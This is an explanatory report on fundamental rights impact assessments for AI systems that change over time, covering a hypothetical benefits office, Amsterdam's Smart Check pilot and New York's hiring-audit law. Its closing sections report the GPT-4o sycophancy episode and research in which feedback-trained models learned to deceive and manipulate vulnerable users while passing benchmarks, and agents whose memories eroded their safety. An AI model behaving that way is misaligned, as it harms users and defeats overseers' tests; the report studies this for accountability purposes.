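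The overall results depend on the rule for combining the ratings. If the assessor always took the higher of two ratings, every overall result in the table would rise by one level. The office would still see that its first safeguard helped only one of the rights, but it might regard the remaining risk as unacceptable. Deployers should therefore publish the individual ratings as well as the overall result.

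### Can the ratings detect what retraining changes?

Now suppose that a new version wrongly flags 60 of these families a month, making twice as many honest families show their bank statements. Over a year, that could affect 720 of the 1,000, so exposure rises to high and likelihood to very high. But the overall risk to private life is still rated high, as before, because severity is only medium.

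Four broad levels help the office decide which harms need attention first, but they are too coarse to trigger a reassessment. The office also needs a numerical limit, such as 40 wrong flags a month, and should look at the individual ratings whenever the count exceeds it.

Rating all 20,000 households together would hide the increase, because the total number of wrong flags falls in this example. The office has to rate families who recently moved as a separate group, as with the Council of Europe's measure of exposure.

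Some groups are harder to identify. The office does not normally record ethnicity, so if families who move often are more likely to belong to an ethnic minority, it may be discriminating without knowing it. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, which allows deployers to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (a feedback loop). The office must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Article 4a permits this check but does not require it.

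The Catalan form also shows how easily data protection can draw attention away from other rights. It combines both assessments in 64 pages, but only the last five cover fundamental rights. An official who has just completed 40 pages on data protection may have little energy left to consider the right to housing, for example. Rijo quotes the 2026 guide's finding that existing data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights. A short rating section is not necessarily a bad one, however, and the designers wanted to avoid long checklists.

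### What ethics adds when no right is breached

The 2026 guide brings the rights assessment into the ethics review of EU-funded research. That review traditionally did not focus specifically on fundamental rights. According to Mantelero, an acceptable AI system must be consistent with both individuals' legal rights and the ethical values of the groups in which it will be used. Researchers and reviewers complete separate questionnaires, and reviewers should ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one.

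The guide is not official EU guidance, and it is less current than its date suggests. Rijo points out that the websites it cites were last consulted in May 2024 and that it does not mention the 2026 amendments. This matters little for its method of rating rights, but deployers should not rely on the guide for deadlines.

One of Mantelero's examples is a robot that keeps children company while they learn. Its suggestions could affect their right to education and their freedom of thought. Even if it respects both, parents may disagree about whether it should encourage competition or cooperation. A legal assessment cannot settle this, because the law allows either.

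The benefits office faces a similar choice. Suppose national law lets it suspend payments during an investigation, tenants can appeal, and a court has found the practice proportionate. A rights assessment could then conclude that the office stays within the law. The office would still have to decide whether it should use this power.

If the average benefit is €400 a month, a six-week suspension withholds about €600. Each month the office would then withhold €30,000 from the 50 households with an irregularity and €90,000 from the 150 honest ones. If it kept paying everyone, it would risk losing at most €30,000, part of which it could recover later, and the honest households would not have to do without €90,000. Some residents may think that the city must protect public money first, while others may think that an institution with a large budget should carry this risk before a family that lives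 from month to month. Both positions are lawful under these assumptions, and the city has to defend the one it chooses.

Random inspections would help to correct the feedback loop in the office's self-learning system, but they would subject tenants with no sign of an irregularity to checks, mainly so that the system makes fewer mistakes about others. If the law permits these inspections, the office still owes these tenants an explanation and should keep the burden on them small.

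Ethical approval cannot replace the rights assessment. Most residents might approve of stricter checks on people who move often, and an ethical assessment based on local values could reflect this. If the checks discriminate unlawfully, the residents' approval does not make them acceptable. Ethics is most useful for choosing among options that already respect fundamental rights.

### The city or the software company?

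Article 27 places the duty on the deployer, as ECP's assessment did. This makes sense for most of the harm in the benefits example, which comes from the city's own suspension policy. The software company may sell the same product to another city that keeps paying benefits to flagged families, where a wrong flag does far less harm to an honest family.

But the city cannot see everything it has to assess. It knows that the system now wrongly flags more families that recently moved, but it may not know whether the new version gives more weight to moving, to late forms or to a combination of the two. Mantelero considers the flow of information from providers to deployers weak. It is even weaker if the provider describes the system only once, when selling it, and the system then changes every month.

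In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) takes this objection further. The committee, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It concluded in September 2026 that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent harm, and calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

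For example, in a contract for the benefits software, the company might accept responsibility for the version it delivers but not for anything the system learns from the city's records. If a later version wrongly flags hundreds of families, the company can blame the investigators' findings, and the city can reply that it had no control over how the software used them. A small city that needs the product may have to accept this clause.

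The committee's principle is sound, but it does not assign the whole task to one side. The company is best able to limit how far a score may move in a month, and the city is best able to prevent rent arrears because it can keep paying. If the law put all responsibility on the company, the city would have less reason to change its suspension policy. The committee was also mainly concerned with who is responsible for harm, while Article 27 concerns who must look for it in advance. A law can require both organisations to look for harm in advance and still decide separately who pays compensation.

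The best arrangement for the benefits office would divide the work but leave the city responsible for the decision to use each version:

- The company tests every new version and tells the city which weights changed, how far scores moved and which groups they moved for.
- The city tells the company how its investigators record findings, and which decisions were overturned on appeal.
- The city rates the effects on tenants' rights and decides whether the new version may go into use.
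- If the company does not supply its results, the city keeps the old version, or stops using the system if the old version is no longer safe.

The company would have to reveal weights it may regard as a trade secret, and the city would have to show an outsider how often it loses appeals, which it may prefer to keep private. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on how to divide responsibilities between companies and their customers. The guidelines could help small deployers most by specifying what a provider must hand over after each retraining.

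South Korea puts more of the burden on suppliers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, asks businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it to make an effort to assess how "high-impact" AI may affect people's fundamental rights. High-impact uses include health care, hiring, loans and certain decisions about public services. State bodies should prefer products whose suppliers have done an assessment. The Act covers recruitment products, which a private employer in the EU can use without a rights assessment, but it only asks suppliers to make an effort to assess them. The Korean rule would also suit the benefits office poorly, because the supplier could assess the scoring software before the sale without anyone assessing the city's decision to suspend payments.

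### Who else takes part

Neither the city nor the company experiences a suspension. Recital 96 of the AI Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital does not create a duty, and none of the six items in Article 27 requires consultation. ENNHRI wants meaningful engagement throughout the process and assessors who have expertise in fundamental rights or access to it.

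The most detailed practical advice for public authorities is in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Its five phases are meant to support a structured discussion about harm, and ECNL insists that the assessment must inform the decision to use a system, not merely justify it afterwards. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* explains that the process includes public reporting, monitoring and review. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, the guide also gives civil society organisations a benchmark for judging an authority's work.

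At the benefits office, how much tenants can influence would depend on when the city invites them. If it invites them after signing the contract, they can suggest a clearer letter or a better complaints form. If it invites them earlier, they can explain that a landlord may give notice before an investigation ends, and the city can make continued payment during an investigation a condition of using the system. Tenants may also notice patterns that are missing from the ratings, for example that families who move between shared flats often cannot produce a new lease by the office's deadline.

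The office needs to consult tenants about a self-learning system more than once, because tenants consulted in January cannot comment on a version that does not yet exist. Few people would attend a meeting about every monthly update, so the office could instead agree with a tenants' organisation on a few figures to send it each month, such as wrong flags by group, the length of investigations and the number of families who fall behind on the rent. The organisation should also have the right to call for a new assessment if these figures get worse. This would remove the main weakness in the duty to update, because the city would no longer be the only one to judge whether something had changed.

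## What happened when assessments were carried out, 2020 to 2026

There is plenty of advice on how to assess AI systems but much less evidence of what the assessments achieve. The most informative cases are a welfare pilot in Amsterdam and New York City's law on hiring software, because outsiders could compare what the organisations reported with what happened.

### What the methods ask

For *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) searched four academic databases and three search engines and wrote to 242 organisations. By September 2021 they had 181 documents, of which 38 were practical methods for assessing AI. Universities produced 16 of these, public bodies produced nine, and the rest came from companies, civil society groups and standards or professional bodies.

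The methods refer most often to human rights. Their ethical questions mainly concern bias, fairness and the misuse of personal data. Fewer cover safety or security separately, fewer still cover environmental effects, and effects on employment come up only once or twice. Only one method distinguishes between short-, medium- and long-term risks. Most describe the benefits of doing an assessment but include little about penalties for not doing one.

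There was broad agreement that organisations should repeat their assessments, for instance after significant changes or every couple of years. One method included a warning that traditional impact assessments treat a system as static, although AI systems may add data and refine their models.

The review covers instructions, not completed assessments, so it can't show whether anyone found a harm by following them. But Stahl and colleagues give an example of how to measure effects. A parole board in the United States introduced machine-learning forecasts gradually, which let a researcher compare cases with and without them. The researcher examined whether the forecasts changed how many prisoners the board released, which ones, and how many were later arrested.

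The hypothetical benefits office could measure the effects of its system by introducing it in half the city first and comparing needless suspensions and rent arrears between the two halves. Measuring the effects of an assessment would require comparing offices that carried one out with similar offices that did not. This is harder because careful offices are more likely to volunteer for one.

### Two proposals

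The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an impact assessment for a planned collection of medical images that the National Health Service (NHS) wanted to make available to companies and academic researchers. The institute reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts to develop the procedure. Stahl and colleagues took this as a sign that AI impact assessments were still at an early stage. Their account gives no example of a project that changed, or that the NHS rejected, because of the procedure.

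*Proposing PaFRIA* describes a participatory version of the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. Its designers refined it over several rounds with deployers, affected people and experts. The discussions exposed six groups of tensions, which the designers turned into principles for involving people in an assessment.

PaFRIA's designers wanted to help deployers meet the original deadline of August 2026. At the time, the European Commission had not yet produced a form. Now that a draft form exists and deployers have until December 2027, PaFRIA may be more useful for filling in the official form with affected people. Its development shows that affected people can help design an assessment, but it does not show that their involvement changes a deployer's decision.

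### What providers and deployers overlook

For a 2025 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed experts and providers and deployers of AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The systems concerned asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also held interviews and focus groups with people whose rights such systems may affect.

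Many people working with high-risk AI did not know how to assess its risks to fundamental rights systematically. Providers generally knew about privacy, data protection and discrimination but often overlooked other rights. For example, providers of software that assesses children's reading often failed to consider the right to education. If the software wrongly rates a child as a poor reader, the child might get easier books and fall behind, even when the software keeps the child's data safe and is equally accurate for boys and girls.

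Many providers relied on human oversight to limit the risks. FRA warned that the people overseeing a system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes, and found no proof that the safeguards in use worked. Interviews can show what people overlook, but not how often their systems cause harm. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only if independent bodies with enough money and expertise check it.

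FRA was also concerned about an exception in the AI Act for systems that perform simple or preparatory tasks, such as handling files. For example, if a benefits office uses software to sort tenants' letters and it puts a bank statement in the wrong file, the investigator may record that the tenant never replied. An organisation that treats the software as harmless might never look for this problem.

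### Smart Check and its safeguards

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to prevent such failures. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select which social assistance applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been choosing them, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators could request bank records and visit homes, which might delay payments. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

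The developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. They also tried to avoid information such as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity.

The Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and the Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms (IAMA). For each flagged application, one employee had to check whether it needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

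Smart Check is therefore also a practical test of the Dutch human rights assessment. The register mentions "several measures" against the risks but does not link them to any particular assessment. The assessment did not stop the project, but it is unclear whether it improved the design.

### The clients' objections

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the plan most strongly. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered using so much personal data disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

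The city reduced the number of variables and removed age, but continued with the project. The benefit recipients had been able to change the model but not to decide whether the city should use one. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, credits citizen participation with contributing to the later decision to stop. That is only partly convincing, because the city ran the pilot a year after the Participation Council had advised against it. In January 2024, two months after the pilot's cancellation, the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) gave as its reason an evaluation showing that the arrangement was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check.

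### Four ways to measure bias

Amsterdam had to define fair treatment before it could test for it. The table shows four measures for the original model, in per cent, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
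| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose application needed no investigation | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

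This choice was reasonable, but it could not make the model fair by every measure. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 out of every 100 people in each of two groups. It also correctly flags 20 out of every 100 in the first group and 10 in the second. The same share of people is wrongly flagged in both groups, but a third of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with half in the second. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

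The true rates were also uncertain, because city staff decided which applications needed investigation. The figures in the table imply that they put about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones in this group. Amsterdam admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been stricter with non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's flags that were counted as correct would have repeated the staff's mistakes.

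### The first test and the correction

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. This was a good safeguard because it exposed errors before the model could cause anyone to lose money.

The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers for the same kind of bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

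To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applications that had needed investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the opposite for applications that had not needed investigation. This weakened the model's association between a foreign background and a faulty application.

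The correction almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants in the old applications. The developers did not try to correct other differences. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often, and Lighthouse Reports found that they did even worse after the correction. The city said it had not examined whether applicants had children.

### The pilot

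The corrected model ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023, though sources disagree on the exact dates. It processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the model also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found it hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

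The model performed poorly partly because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. It therefore greatly overestimated how many applications were faulty. Raising the score needed to flag someone would have reduced investigations, but would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

Chance may explain some of the gap. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women compared with 80 men. A model that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this large by chance about one time in six. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

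The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. This calculation suggests the request was realistic. But at the same error rates, another 4,800 applications would have led to more than 500 further wrong flags. The city could have avoided most of the harm by returning to the method of its first test, in which a flag had no consequences for the applicant.

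### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, had recommended stopping. He thought the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. In April 2024, the city council accepted the decision.

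The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city returned to selection by caseworkers, although its tests had shown that they were also biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but repeatedly postponed it. Stopping the model was defensible, since the city could not show that the model was an improvement, but applicants were no better off than before.

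Smart Check did not learn continuously and was closer to a locked system, but its history matters for systems that do learn. A single round of retraining removed one bias on old data but made things worse for parents, a group nobody at the city was checking. An office that retrains its model every month runs this risk each time.

The pilot also shows why good results on past cases are not enough to approve a new version. Before approving each new version, the benefits office could run it on recent claims without suspending anyone's payments, have investigators re-examine a sample, and count the wrong flags for each group.

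### New York's compulsory audits

Amsterdam largely assessed its own model, whereas New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires independent audits. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have the tools tested every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools.

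Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool.

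*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some might not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or carries enough weight in the decision, so two employers using the same software could have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had chosen not to use these tools for jobs in New York, which suggests that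 the law can change behaviour even when it produces no audit.

The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail this test. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers with bad results have a reason to hide them, so the published audits are probably not typical. Before the students began their search, one employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

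### What the audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one.

Many audits lacked information on applicants' sex or race, which could change the results. In the example above, suppose there were 20 more applicants whose sex the employer did not know, and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women would fall to 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from the published 0.8 to 0.67. If all were men, the ratio would rise to 0.96. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for the missing data, they found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8.

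The researchers also noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the old results. This is especially harmful for a self-learning system, because outsiders need both audits to see whether the system has become worse for a group. The researchers saved permanent copies and recommended a central public collection of audits.

An annual audit is also of little use for judging later versions of a tool that retrains every month. Another difficulty is that the law lets employers that use the same vendor's model combine their data for an audit. That makes sense for a locked model, but if each employer's copy has learned separately, the combined result could look good even when one copy disadvantages women.

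### Who checks the auditors?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison excludes employers that had published none.

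The department relied mainly on complaints, but people had trouble making them. The comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to test it, and 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A rejected applicant is also unlikely to know whether software caused the rejection, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers broke the law.

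Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more thoroughly, track when they were due and consult technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the department would need to look for violations to know how common they are.

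New York's experience shows that an outside auditor's independence achieves little if the employer decides whether the law applies, pays for the audit and can leave a bad result unpublished without much risk.

### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Jacob Metcalf, Andrew Selbst and other critics argue that assessors tend to define impacts in terms they can manage. An organisation can calculate and reduce an error rate, but it may have no procedure for deciding whether to judge people by a risk score at all. The assessment then covers the problems the organisation knows how to solve, and the completed form makes the project look acceptable.

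The providers FRA interviewed concentrated on privacy and discrimination, for which they had established procedures. New York's auditors measure differences by sex and race, but the law doesn't require them to examine age or disability. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council asked the city to abandon the project, and the city responded by changing the variables. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions about profiling, which she called "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

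Stahl and colleagues describe a related danger called ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical language to avoid regulation or criticism. They also point out that most of the 38 methods begin with the benefits of AI and then cover ways to limit its drawbacks. That order makes it less likely that anyone will ask whether people would be better off without the system. CECU wants participants to be able to halt or refuse a system, and it wants organisations to document their discussions and justify their decisions.

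Defenders of assessments can reply that written records and public scrutiny improve practice even if the first assessment is too narrow. The best example is Amsterdam, which gave journalists its code, several versions of the model and its documentation. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' files, so the journalists designed tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. The tests revealed the effect on parents, which the city had not looked for. But the journalists had to trust these totals, because city staff could have altered them and could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

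Because Canada publishes its scores, outsiders can also see that the employment insurance system was only three points short of the level that requires peer review. But publication changes nothing unless someone examines the record and the department has a reason to respond.

The critics are right that measuring a system can take the place of asking whether to use it. But measurement also ended Smart Check, which had continued despite the Participation Council's broader objection until figures on wrong flags made that politically impossible. The benefits office therefore needs both to consult tenants early and to keep its limit on wrong flags.

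### Has anyone followed a system that learned?

The longest study of outcomes, *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's employment service between September 2017 and September 2022. Staff there search for candidates with TalentClue, a commercial platform, and then choose whom to recommend to employers. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, which developed the audit method.

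Men and women fared almost equally overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the men's rate. There were no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. An audit of the software's recommendations alone could have missed their absence. Information on gender was missing from 24 per cent of the records.

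The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the other. Nobody outside the vendor knows how TalentClue matches candidates or whether it learned from earlier choices, so the improvement could have come from the software, the staff, the applicants or the kinds of jobs on offer.

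RisCanvi, a system introduced in Catalonia in 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, has also changed. According to CECU, the authorities have updated it at least twice and commissioned an outside audit in 2023. Outside researchers found that it tended to rate prisoners' risk too high. The updates were deliberate, so the findings concern a locked system that people occasionally revised.

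As far as is known, none of these studies followed a system after it had learned from its own use. Smart Check came closest among the cases with a documented model, because outsiders could compare the versions before and after retraining, but the city stopped it before the model could learn from the people it had selected. Barcelona has years of outcomes but lacks the history of the software. An auditor would need both, along with a record of when each version was in use, to determine whether learning helped or harmed the people it affected.

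## Systems that learn from their users, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot can seriously affect people without deciding anything about them. Suppose the hypothetical city adds one to its website to answer tenants' questions about suspended payments, and retrains it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A tenant asks whether the bank statements have to arrive by Friday. They do, or the benefit will stop. But a false, reassuring answer gets a better rating, because the tenant rates it at once and loses the money weeks later. If many tenants rate answers this way, retraining makes false reassurance more common. An assessment that starts from the office's decisions could easily overlook the chatbot, although the tenant loses the same rent money.

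General-purpose assistants, companion apps and personal agents (assistants that carry out tasks for their users) raise this problem on a much larger scale. Some count as self-learning because their developers retrain them on users' reactions, and some because they keep notes about their users.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Its replies also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

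To train such updates, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

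The company evaluated the combined model before release. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, as did ratings and usage in a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and no release test measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the staff who talk to each new model at length, who said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

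OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the model had learned to get.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that guide the model in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

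OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if ratings look good and nobody can measure the problem exactly. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned trials with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. The promise to block releases matters most, because the April release went ahead despite testers' unease. The volunteers may help less, since people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably not those who depend on it most.

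### Manipulation learned from ratings

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown how far training on ratings can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and mostly used the same model to play its users. In each round the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones. The experiments used 128,000 starting prompts in four kinds of situation:

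| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user discusses a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, with a therapy chatbot | Support for the wish | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Confirm a booking that doesn't exist, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
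| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed them too.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then reduced the share of users who would reward harmful replies to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify these users from details about their character, and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It also did this when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

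Ordinary tests can miss such a pattern. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in half of its conversations with this 2 per cent of users and in none of the others. About 1 per cent of all conversations would be harmful, and a tester who read 100 random ones would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. If the tester instead read 100 conversations with vulnerable users, about 50 would be harmful. Two per cent of 500 million weekly users would be 10 million people, although nobody knows the real share.

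Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, and they did not change at all when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. This is worse than a plain failure, because an assessor who relied on the scores would think the remedy had worked.

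The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking situation it led to a different deception. The chatbot stopped falsely confirming bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. An assessor who checked only for false confirmations would have approved the chatbot.

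The main limitation is that no real users took part. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call the setup for getting the models to try harmful behavior unrealistic. The experiments show what training can produce if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. Some evidence does come from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o episode confirms that users' ratings can push a widely used model in a harmful direction, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

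### Learning without a new model

A system can also learn without any retraining. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, explain that the weights of deployed language models mostly stay fixed, while agents built on them change in other ways. They save notes, write tools, store skills for later tasks and rearrange the steps of their work. In the simplest case, an agent's answer is

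*y* = *f*(*x*, *M*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* the user's request and *M* the notes that the agent retrieves. The model stays the same, but the agent adds to *M* as it works. Such a system is technically locked if *M* counts as part of the input. Calling it locked would be misleading in an ethical assessment, because the agent writes *M* itself and people who make the same request in March and June may get different answers.

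Suppose an investigator at the benefits office tells an AI assistant in March that late forms usually mean fraud. The assistant saves the remark. In June, when it summarises the file of a tenant who sent a form late from hospital, it calls the delay suspicious. The supplier has not released a new version, so a rule requiring an assessment for each release would not apply.

Products that work this way are already available. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, that write lasting notes about their users by default. Hermes-Agent also revises its notes in the background. Both agents can save skills, but OpenClaw's users have to turn that feature on. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

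### Safety that declines with experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such changes can undo a model's safety training. They kept the model's weights fixed while a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it drew from them. When the agent used these strategies, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

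The decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, in the preceding ten rounds the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and saved the connection between refunds and good ratings. The safety measurements are rough because each used only ten test requests. A busy agent could go through 60 conversations in a morning, so a review at the end of the month might not catch the problem until the agent had dealt with thousands more customers.

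Tools and working methods can cause harm too. One agent wrote a tool to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In another experiment, a system rearranged its own steps to write better code, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. It had added a step that chose the best of three answers, and this step favoured detailed answers even when the detail made them more dangerous.

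The remedies Shao and colleagues tried worked only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original level.

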